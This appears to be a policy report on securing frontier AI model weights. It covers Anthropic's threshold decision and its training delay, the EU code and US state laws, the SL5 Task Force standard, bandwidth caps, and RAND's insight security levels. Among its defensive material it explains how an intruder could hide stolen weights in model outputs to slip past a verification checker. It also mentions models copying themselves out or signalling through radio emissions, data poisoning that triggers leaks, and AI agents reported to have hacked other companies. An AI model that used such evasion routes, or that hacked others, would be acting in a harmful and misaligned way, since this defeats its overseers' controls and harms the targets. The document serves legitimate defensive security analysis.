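On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that an earlier amendment had said the company "may imminently meet" it. Anthropic based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment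 uncertain. Zinner points out that the two judgements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

Under the 2025 policy, a very similar threshold required at least ASL-4 security, meant to protect against theft by states. Under the current policy, the decision means Anthropic thinks developers in its position should have security roughly at SL4, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to have that security itself. Anthropic's own plan calls for the research projects, central records, tests of its models and safeguards, and published risk reports with outside review.

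The commitments that depend on competitors probably don't fill the gap. Anthropic would have to delay if it had a clear lead, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote later that month that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would also have to match its competitors if all of them had strong protection, but it would be very difficult to establish that they all did.

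Anthropic says it has ASL-3 protection. In its roadmap, it thought AI might automate or dramatically accelerate research as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have met most of its goals by then. When it announced that it had met the threshold, it had finished the two research projects, but the deadlines for its central records and its broad security improvements were seven weeks and nearly eight months away, respectively. Because the decision is based on expected progress, some of that work may still be ready before the models Anthropic is worried about arrive.

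### A training delay to improve security

Later in November, Anthropic delayed a model partly because of weight security. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the industry should slow down enough to develop AI safely, but not stop altogether. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he said Anthropic had decided its next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It therefore moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

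*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects. Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

The six-week delay counts against the fear that Anthropic would never pause after dropping its commitment to do so. Anthropic acted without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei called the delay very substantial in such a close race. But six weeks is short compared with the time major security work takes, and Anthropic's list of improvements runs to July 2027. The passage announcing the delay also includes no RAND level or other test for the "higher standard", so outsiders can't tell how far Anthropic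 was from meeting that standard or whether it will have met it when training begins.

Williams and Freund argued in March that a company so worried about collective action should push harder for regulation. Amodei now proposes laws that would block companies from training or deploying models that pass certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that very low risk would require many years of slowdown and an agreement with China. The laws Amodei proposes would also apply to Anthropic's US competitors, which would remove part of Anthropic's reason for not committing to SL4, but legislators would have to decide how much security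 each threshold requires.

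## How the EU code of practice and US state laws require weight security

In March 2025, the experts drafting the EU's code of practice for AI proposed RAND's SL3 as the minimum security for the weights of the most capable models. The final code, published in July, leaves each developer to decide which attackers to defend against. California and New York have passed laws that cover weight security but don't specify a security level.

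### How SL3 entered and left the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", its term for the most capable ones. The code of practice describes how developers can meet this and other duties. Independent experts wrote it for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

The code's second draft contained detailed rules for storing weights. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an industry submission, objected that such rules would lock in current practices. It asked for requirements based on outcomes, with the details left to existing technical standards. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) made RAND's SL3 goal the requirement in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and turned the detailed rules into examples. They said they were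 responding to feedback that the security measures were too prescriptive. The SL3 requirement gave developers more flexibility, because they could use any measures that would stop a crime syndicate or an insider.

The third draft also called for at least SL4 from developers that could reasonably foresee attacks from RAND's OC4 class. This provision might have covered almost every frontier developer, since leading states run many such operations and have obvious reasons to want the best models.

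The final version of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes no RAND level in its security commitment or list of measures.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers to stop | Well-resourced non-state attackers and insiders, human or AI | Those the developer names, including non-state outsiders and insiders |
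| RAND level | At least SL3 or equivalent, and SL4 if the developer foresees OC4 attackers | None |
| Specific measures | Examples only | A list, from which developers can depart if they achieve the same objectives |
| What to protect | Unreleased weights, plus training code, training data and algorithmic insights | Models and their physical infrastructure, with detailed measures for unreleased weights |
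| Models weaker than a downloadable one | Covered | Exempt |
| End of the duty | Secure deletion, or a decision to release the weights | Secure deletion, or the weights becoming publicly downloadable |

Industry pressure may have helped to remove SL3, but there is little evidence that it did. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another industry submission, calls the draft overly complex and inflexible and suggests merging the security commitment with others, but it doesn't mention SL3.

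Developers can still choose SL3. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, requires SL3 before a company develops a model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. An earlier template, *safety security framework*, made SL3 the minimum and called for more security when a model posed greater risks. METR stresses that the final code doesn't prescribe METR's tiers or the measures attached to them, and that those measures may not be enough.

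### Naming the attackers and choosing the measures

The final code, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, requires developers that have signed it to start by defining a Security Goal, which names the attackers their defences should stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the developer expects. The goal must also take account of what the developer's models can do now and may do later.

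Like RAND's OC3, the code covers non-state outsiders and insiders, but it doesn't specify how capable they are. One company could prepare for a lone hacker and another for a crime syndicate, and both could claim to cover non-state outsiders. The code is stricter than RAND's SL2 in one respect, because SL2 doesn't account for insiders.

The developer then applies a list of measures, each tied to an objective. They include:

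- ordinary protections for the company's network, such as multi-factor authentication, email filtering and regular software updates
- a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, encryption, and confidential computing "as appropriate"
- security reviews of any software that can reach the weights, methods such as output limits, and a check at least every six months of who has access
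- background checks, training for staff on insider threats, and isolated environments to stop a model from copying itself out
- simulated attacks, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, integrity tests for staff, and a team that responds to alerts

Many of these measures also appear in RAND's SL3 benchmark, and RAND lists confidential computing at SL4. But the code rarely specifies how strict a measure must be. For example, RAND suggests figures for output limits, while the code gives none. The code also calls for limiting the number of people with less restricted access to the weights, but it sets no maximum. Its list omits a second person's approval for changes to sensitive code, which SL3 requires. A developer could therefore apply the whole list and still fall well short of SL3.

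A developer's framework must also define measurable risk tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and describe the security needed at each tier. Signatories write their own hazard scale, containment goal and mapping between them. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its confirmation, while the public gets only a summary, where necessary. To compare companies, the office first has to work out whether they mean equally capable attackers by terms such as "organised criminals".

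### When the duty ends

The code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model because a better one is already publicly available. For other models, the commitment applies until the weights become publicly downloadable or the developer securely deletes them.

Under the third draft, the developer of a model more capable than any downloadable one would have needed at least SL3 security from before training began. The final code instead requires the developer to set its own security goal and apply the listed measures or equivalents.

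In October, another company publishes the weights of a better model. The final code's exemption now applies, so the security commitment no longer requires the first developer to protect its weights. The third draft had no such exemption and would still have required SL3. If the first developer publishes its own weights the following March, the duty would end under either version, but under the third draft it would have ended slightly earlier, when the developer decided to publish. A thief could then have taken the weights before anyone had checked that they were safe to release.

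The exemption is harder to apply to a model that is worse than the published one at most tasks but much better at designing pathogens, because the security commitment doesn't specify whether "inferior" means inferior overall or in every dangerous ability. Elsewhere, the code has a stricter test for treating a model as "similarly safe" to another. The model must score no higher than the other on tests of general ability or of abilities relevant to the particular risk, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. The pathogen model would fail that test. Signatories are also supposed to interpret the code's commitments in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk, which is a good reason to keep protecting such a model.

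Read literally, the exemption also applies if the better model became downloadable through theft. If one company's security failed and a thief put its best model online, every developer with a weaker model could stop applying the code's security measures. This follows from the exemption's reasoning, since the better model would then be available to everyone.

### What the EU can enforce

The code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are binding. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. ALLAI's policy analysis *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as the default way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. A company that hasn't signed must still secure its models adequately, but can demonstrate this in other ways. Even for signatories, following the code isn't conclusive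 evidence of compliance with the Act.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 and can demand information, examine models, order safeguards and have a model withdrawn. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

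The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and uses its formal powers if those aren't enough. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, a Commission spokesman said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports.

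Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that by mid-October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other companies. Constantin adds that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the affair as the first test of the rules. The incidents did not involve the theft of a developer's weights, so they give little indication of how strong a Security Goal the office will expect.

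### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't name a RAND level, specify the attackers' capabilities or list security measures.

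California's law, as quoted by METR, also requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A future standard based on RAND's levels could therefore influence what California expects of developers, though they would only have to explain how they approach it.

Developers have to follow their own frameworks, so a company that promises SL3 is legally bound to meet it, even though the law itself doesn't require SL3. The company can revise its framework later if it publishes the change and its reasons. The legal duty makes published promises more meaningful, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less or to use flexible terms such as "adequate" security.

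SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a foreign government could hold a stolen model for years without the theft meeting that condition.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required "reasonable" administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorised access that could lead to critical harm, including by "sophisticated actors". The phrase suggests attackers well above RAND's OC1, but a court would have to decide whether it meant a skilled criminal gang or a state intelligence agency. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Like SB 53, the act doesn't name a RAND level.

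### What a compulsory scale would need

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) examines how governments and industries get companies to comply with security standards. It draws on case studies of seven US compliance regimes in nuclear power, chemicals, health care and other sectors, and on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. It found that a regime needs clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, penalties or other means of enforcement, and an overseer with enough authority, money and expertise. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security had more gaps.

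The EU has an overseer and strong penalties, but its requirements are vague and its checks on security look weaker. The code calls for independent security reviews only if a developer's internal expertise is inadequate. The AI Office can request access to a model to evaluate it, but testing what a model can do doesn't show whether someone could steal its weights. Recalling a model takes it off the market but doesn't protect the copy on the developer's servers.

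Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches that the United States could take.

| Approach | Who would have to comply | Main checks | Expected security | Burden on industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards enforced by government | All developers of high-risk models | Audits, inspections and government break-in tests | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want federal business | Outside assessors and regular scans for flaws | Medium | Medium |
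| Certification by industry | Developers that choose to join | Outside auditors and regular scans for flaws | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody | No common system | Low | Low |

Only the first approach includes explicit goals for protecting against nation-states, and it would need a new law from Congress. It would also let the government run its own break-in tests, much as Nevo has proposed. The ratings are the researchers' judgements about hypothetical regimes.

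The study also found that effective regimes adjust their demands to a company's risk and resources. The third draft of the EU code did this only partly. It let developers prioritize riskier models but set the same SL3 minimum for every model with systemic risk, even any weaker than a free alternative. The exemption in the final code does this better.

### Should the law name a level?

If a rule names a security level, developers know in advance what they have to achieve, whereas under a word like "adequate" a company may find out what the regulator expects only after losing its weights. A shared minimum also reduces the collective-action problem that both Google DeepMind and Anthropic describe, because no company could save money by protecting its weights less than the law required. If all developers had to report on the same scale, a regulator could compare them without interpreting each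 company's description of its attackers.

The usual objection to a fixed rule, that it will become outdated, applies more to a list of measures than to a goal such as stopping ten professionals with $1 million. With a goal, developers can change their defences as attacks improve. But RAND's attacker classes could become outdated too. If AI tools let two people do the work of ten, the headcount in OC3 would no longer describe the same threat. A law that named SL3 would need to specify which edition of RAND's definitions applied and who could update them.

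It would also need to specify whether SL3 meant RAND's goal or its benchmark. The third draft used the goal. The benchmark would be easier to check, but RAND never intended it as a standard, and some of its measures would make poor law. For example, the SL3 benchmark calls for at least 24 security staff. A start-up with 60 employees would have to assign 40% of them to security, even if a smaller team could protect the weights just as well.

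These problems are more manageable at SL3 than at SL4 or SL5, where RAND's experts disagreed about whether any known measures would stop a state. If a regulator fined a company for failing to reach SL4, both sides could probably find respected experts to support their view of whether the company's defences were sufficient.

Legislators could also require developers to report their security goals in RAND's terms without setting a minimum. The EU code already requires signatories to name the attackers they intend to defend against, so they would only need to add the closest RAND class and say whether they have reached the matching security level or are still aiming for it. The AI Office could then compare companies easily, for example when one is preparing for OC2 attackers and another for OC4. It would still need to test whether their defences worked and decide whether defending against OC2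 was enough for the model in question.

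## The SL5 standard: turning the top level into specifications

In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and it left open how an AI developer could do so and still get its work done. The SL5 Task Force has since begun writing specifications for networks, chips, buildings and staff. It published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026.

### A deadline and an option

The task force began in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, led by Lisa Thiergart and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner. Thiergart and colleagues describe a technical track of about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. Industry security leaders advise them in a separate executive track. The contributors they thank include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's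 deputy chief information security officer, and a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency. Being thanked doesn't mean that these people or their employers endorse the standard.

The task force wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to, by 2028 or 2029, but isn't asking them to adopt it now. The Institute for Security and Technology's web page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the activation time as three to six months. The institute also expects that, on the default path, AI will reach the thresholds for automated research before anyone reaches SL5.

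That would be too late to serve the standard's main purpose of protecting a developer that is close to fully automating AI research. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own automated-research threshold, at least two years before the end of the task force's target period.

Taking six months to activate SL5 also leaves the weights at a lower level of security until the work is finished, and the developer can't recover a copy stolen in the meantime. To be safe, the developer would have to decide to activate SL5 at least six months before a leading state makes stealing the weights a top priority, and states don't announce such decisions.

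The team has since become a separate organisation with Thiergart as chief executive, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS. It is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers and has yet to write the next edition of the standard.

### An overlay on a government catalogue

The standard builds on NIST SP 800-53, a US catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use. Many of its controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in. The task force wrote an overlay that fills in some of these blanks and adds guidance for AI. For example, one NIST control requires two people to approve certain commands, which each organisation chooses. In the overlay, the task force tells developers to focus on operations that involve the weights or the keys protecting them, and says that one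 of the two people must be a weight custodian, a member of the most heavily vetted group of employees.

Version 0.1 covers only measures that a developer must plan years ahead, mainly buildings, hardware and staff. An online edition by Thiergart and colleagues, updated in June 2026 but still numbered 0.1, lists 43 controls. Meeting everything in version 0.1 would not be enough to reach SL5, which also requires many ordinary controls. The task force plans to take these from existing high-security rules, such as the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6.

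The standard applies to "covered models", those that cross capability thresholds the developer has chosen for SL5 protection. Like RAND, the task force specifies the protection and leaves others to decide which models need it.

### A network within a network

A developer following the standard does its most sensitive work on an "SL5 Network" with no connection to any outside network. The network can link several sites, including some in other cities. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic.

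This network contains smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves. They hold the weights of covered models and every system that needs direct access to those weights, such as those that train and run the models. Each enclave must be in a single building, and nobody can write and test code interactively inside it. The developer must test each program and sign it cryptographically, and the AI chips run only code with a valid signature.

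Suppose a covered model designs an experiment to improve AI training. The model runs in the enclave and sends its plan out over a restricted link. The experiment then runs elsewhere on the SL5 Network, in a confined environment with few privileges, so its code doesn't need a full human review. Researchers can test ideas quickly without letting unreviewed code near the weights. Interpretability research would slow down more, because its tools often need to read the weights and would have to be tested and signed first.

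The chips also have to support confidential computing. The standard requires each chip to control access to its own memory, so that an intruder who takes over the host computer can't override the protection.

For buildings, Thiergart and colleagues adapt ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold closely restricted intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and every entrance has two interlocking doors. The adapted rules ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones, and allow windows only where safety codes require them. The racks that hold covered models need shielding that weakens radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power. The shielding guards against side-channel attacks, and the task force thinks an advanced model might deliberately vary its emissions to send messages out.

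The standard sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, which are separate from RAND's security levels. SenL-1 is for ordinary corporate access and SenL-5 is for weight custodians. Employees at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts, and those at SenL-4 and SenL-5 also go through interviews. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present.

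The supply chain rules cover hardware and data. Developers must check components for tampering, test a sample of AI chips before accepting delivery, and pass their security requirements on to their suppliers' subcontractors. They must also hold outside data in a physically separate area while software screens it for content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model. People then review all or a sample of what the software flags.

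### Limiting how fast the weights can leave

If all these defences fail, hardware still limits how much data can leave the enclave per second. A one-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) would take about 93 days to leave at one megabit (a million bits) per second, but just over two hours at one gigabit per second.

One megabit is only an example, because the standard sets no figure. *Prevent Exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force's June 2026 text of this control, tells developers to base the limit on the model's size and the threat they expect.

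A slow theft gives the developer more time to notice. If the developer's monitoring has a 1% chance of catching the thief on any given day, the thief has about a 39% chance (0.99⁹³) of staying unnoticed for 93 days. If the daily chance of detection is 5%, the thief's chance of staying unnoticed that long falls below 1%.

Thieves may also need to move much less than a terabyte. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that compression could make the weights 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss of quality. The table shows the effect of this compression. Its last row uses the cap RAND suggested for SL4, 5% of the weights' size per year.

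| Outbound limit | Full terabyte | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 6 days | 22 hours |
| 50 gigabytes per year | 20 years | 15 months | 73 days |

RAND's suggested cap for SL4 averages less than 13,000 bits per second, so a limit of one megabit per second at SL5 would be almost 80 times looser than RAND's cap for the level below. A developer that accounts for compression of the weights would need a limit closer to RAND's.

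A limit of 50 gigabytes a year may be workable for internal work. At six bytes per word, it allows about 23 million words a day, far more than a research team could read, though thousands of AI agents could use it up. The task force suggests saving bandwidth by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them out, or sending only a high-level plan for a weaker model to carry out.

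Developers could also compress the answers. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers concisely and then compressed the text, together reducing it to about 3% of its original size. They also tried a version of Twenty Questions in which a small model asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions and uses the one-bit answers to improve its own solution. Of the problems that the small model had got wrong but a larger one could solve, this let it solve 23–72% on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones.

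Much of that improvement came from giving the small model more time to think. On a school mathematics benchmark, it solved 19% of such problems when it answered its own questions and 23% with the large model's help. On a programming benchmark, the figures were 36% and 38%. Concise rewriting therefore looks like the more useful method for now.

### Checking answers for hidden weights

A model that serves the public sends out far more data than an enclave would allow. An intruder who controls its servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) presents a way to detect this, intended to move a system from SL3 towards SL4.

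A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token it knows, and software picks one using random-looking numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, the choice should nearly always be the same. The proposed system works as follows:

1. The developer logs every prompt, answer and seed.
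2. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample of the logged answers, which the intruder can't predict.
3. The server recalculates which tokens the model should have chosen. It already has the full answer, so it can check every position at once, which is much cheaper than writing the answer again.
4. The security team investigates answers that differ too much from the recalculated ones.

Honest runs don't always produce the same tokens, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. The checker therefore has to accept any token that an honest run could plausibly have produced, and an intruder can hide information by choosing among the acceptable tokens. In the experiments, the checker would accept more than one token at about 2% of positions. The intruder can convey nothing where only one token is acceptable, one bit where two are, and almost 17 bits with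 a free choice among 100,000.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, an intruder trying to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing data to carry stolen weights. If a service sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one day. With weights 16 times smaller, it would take about 13 days.

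The paper is inconsistent about its false alarm rate, which is below 1% in the abstract but 0.01% in the main text. The checker scores individual tokens, so a service that checks a billion tokens a day would get up to 10 million false alarms at the first rate and 100,000 at the second. At either rate, the security team would have to look for patterns rather than investigate each alarm.

The method also assumes that the intruder can't alter the logs, compromise the trusted server or send data out by another route. An intruder might find prompts that leave more choices open than ordinary conversations do. But the 0.5% figure assumes an intruder who exploits every available choice perfectly, which would be very hard in practice.

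### What the task force hasn't solved

The bandwidth limit makes it hard to train one model at several sites, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates that can each be as large as the model itself. The standard forbids network connections between enclaves, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that couriers could synchronise some kinds of training once a day, but concede that training across sites may be infeasible. They ask whether network links could ever be secure enough to relax the rule.

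Suitable chips don't exist yet either. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of the protection depends on the host's main processor, and the manufacturers' security claims exclude physical attacks. Current designs also don't stop an attacker from combining permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. New security features take years to design, and developers have to request them before the manufacturer finalises the chip. Developers could instead restrict the chips to larger blocks of code that they have already checked for leaks, but this may complicate their software.

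The task force is also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a state's agents. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict monitoring, and the vetting has to work for foreign staff, on whom AI companies depend heavily. Under the March text, companies vetted their own staff and might also need the government's help. The June revision, SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, gives companies two options. They can enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff, or they can use the five sensitivity levels on their own. The partnership gives the strongest assurance but may need new laws. An article in Just Security argues that AI companies can keep hiring foreign researchers by adapting the access plans that other industries use for export-controlled technology, with vetting as a key part.

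Software that screens outside data can't reliably detect content from a sophisticated attacker, and the task force says fixing this needs a research breakthrough. Keeping the data in a separate area prevents anyone from skipping the screening, but it doesn't help if the screening misses the attack. Human reviewers can't check everything the software might miss, because a frontier model needs far more training data than people could read.

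The standard lets a company's own chief security officer certify its buildings. The task force considers it an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

### The case for a national programme

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo (2025) argues that companies won't solve these problems alone, because they bear only part of the harm if someone compromises their models. For example, a foreign state might plant a hidden flaw in a model for use in wartime, which wouldn't affect the company's profits in peacetime. Companies also face the collective-action problem that Google DeepMind and Anthropic describe.

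He proposes a US programme, led from the White House over two to three years, that would cover software, hardware, staff, facilities and shared security operations. Defence researchers would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and prove mathematically that the new code behaves as intended. The government would share some of its anti-tampering technology, map the supply chain for AI hardware and perhaps stockpile critical components.

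The most expensive part is a set of SL5 data centres. Nevo would start with small pilots that can run models but not train them. In an emergency, the pilots would also house a model found after training to need SL5. The full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them through public-private partnerships, like the US Department of Energy's national laboratories.

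Nevo says that creating the option of SL5 doesn't in itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to use it straight away. That is true of research into better tools, but less true of buildings and chips. A developer that wants to be able to activate SL5 within six months has to choose its sites and hardware years earlier, and those choices restrict what it can do in the meantime. The option's cost is also uncertain. The standard gives no estimate, and Nevo's figure includes data centres that someone might have built anyway, so the extra cost of securing them could be much lower.

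Supply chains are another reason for doubt. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that most fabrication and packaging of AI chips happens in Taiwan, and that moving supply chains to the United States would take years. A project built with existing components could contain hidden Chinese sabotage. The report still doesn't treat this as a reason to abandon a national project, and argues that the risk can be reduced at considerable cost.

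Thiergart raised similar problems in her 2025 talk *Security*. She said there was no time to move the supply chain or to hire only US citizens, and that government clearances were too slow. She also said that strictly compartmentalising information would reduce productivity too much, and that few engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. The standard reflects these concerns by allowing remote offices and private vetting. These compromises make SL5 more practical, but each also gives a state another way to gain access.

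There is still little evidence on feasibility beyond prototypes such as Anthropic's. The task force's mock data centres should provide better evidence, particularly if they show how much working inside them slows researchers down.

### Do RAND and the task force mean the same thing by SL5?

RAND and the task force assume the same attacker, an OC5 operation, but differ on what a defender has to protect and how.

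| | RAND's SL5, 2024 | Task force's standard, version 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | "Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations | "Could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations |
| What to protect | Weights, against theft | Weights, research secrets, and models' inputs and outputs, against theft, tampering and disruption |
| Public service | Allowed from copies outside the isolated network | No publicly accessible systems on the SL5 Network |
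| Measures | Estimated minimum for the whole level | Only those with long lead times |
| Independent layers of security | Eight | No number given |

The task force's goal is slightly more ambitious because it drops the words "be claimed to" and "most". Its wider list of things to protect is a more important difference. If a developer's weights are safe from every state but an attacker can secretly corrupt its training data, the developer could meet RAND's goal for SL5 and fail the task force's. RAND also grades the protection of research secrets on a separate scale, so a developer could get one RAND level for its weights and another for its research secrets, while the task force has a single level for both.

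Nevo's proposal also uses SL5 in the broader sense, since his sprint is meant to protect AI systems from malicious changes and sabotage as well as theft.

Serving the public is the hardest difference to resolve. A company could run its research on an SL5 Network and serve customers from an ordinary data centre. If both hold the same weights, a thief would target the ordinary data centre, and the company wouldn't have SL5 in RAND's sense. To reach it, the company would have to keep its most capable models for internal use, or serve customers from hardware that RAND doubted anyone could yet build. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether developers could keep running models at all under SL5. The standard answers that question for internal use but not for serving customers.

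A developer that claims SL5 should therefore state which document and version it means, which models the claim covers, and whether any copies of their weights are kept elsewhere.

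## RAND's second ladder for algorithmic insights, and the assets left over

RAND's original levels measure how well a developer protects its weights. A thief might gain even more by learning how the developer trains its models. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a second ladder for this knowledge. They call the original levels weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) and the new ones insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). Both ladders use the same five classes of attacker, so ISL3, like WSL3, should stop a crime syndicate or an insider.

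### What counts as an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that materially improve AI systems, for example by making them more efficient or capable. They distinguish three kinds:

- Training insights change how a developer builds a model. Examples are a new architecture, a better way to clean training data, or a discovery about how performance grows with computing power.
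- Post-training insights improve a model cheaply after its main training. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings to teach a model to give more helpful answers.
- Inference insights make a model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. They include scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks.

The insight levels can therefore protect some of the systems around a model. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind expects such systems to produce much of any acceleration in AI research.

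The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and methods that are already public, unless a company has built a public method into its proprietary system. Like the 2024 levels, the new ones deal with secrecy. They cover tampering and disruption only where these affect secrecy.

An insight is harder to protect if it is short, if many people need it for their work, or if outsiders can infer it from the product. Competitors could easily notice the idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. Participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that even an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

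### Twenty experts and 44 attacks

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and another ten took part remotely in their own time. The experts judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and how well various measures would stop them. The researchers compared the two sets of judgements to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts.

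Most of the 20 specialised in security or espionage. RAND lists only one under AI research and one under AI safety. The group was well placed to judge how someone might steal an insight, but less so to judge how much the defences would slow research. This is a significant weakness because the strictest measures mainly restrict researchers.

The study lists 44 attack vectors, including six that it adds specifically for insights.

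| New attack vector | How it works | Example or reason for concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elicitation | A spy draws out technical details in a friendly conversation | AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly, especially at conferences |
| Former employees | People who leave take their knowledge with them | In 2025, US prosecutors accused an employee of a large technology firm of uploading its technical information and leaving to start a company |
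| External surveillance | An attacker watches or listens from outside the building | In 1980, US drug agents used a telescope to read labels in a flat across the street |
| Internal surveillance | An attacker hides a camera or microphone inside | A plaque that the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow in 1945 contained a bug that US intelligence didn't find until 1952 |
| Shoulder surfing | Someone looks at a screen or desk | In 2016 tests at 46 companies, hired hackers succeeded in 91% of attempts |
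| Data poisoning to extract insights | Corrupted training data teaches a model to leak insights when it meets a trigger | Security staff at frontier AI companies told RAND they worry about this |

Most of these attacks could help someone copy a terabyte of weights only as a step in a larger operation. The experts were most concerned about human intelligence gathering, which includes elicitation, bribery and seduction. They also thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and tampered open-source software, because these attacks depend mainly on the defender's mistakes.

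RAND describes the other 38 vectors as inherited from its 2024 list of 38, but the two lists aren't identical. For example, the category for access to data and networks grew from three vectors to nine, and RAND marks only two of the nine as new.

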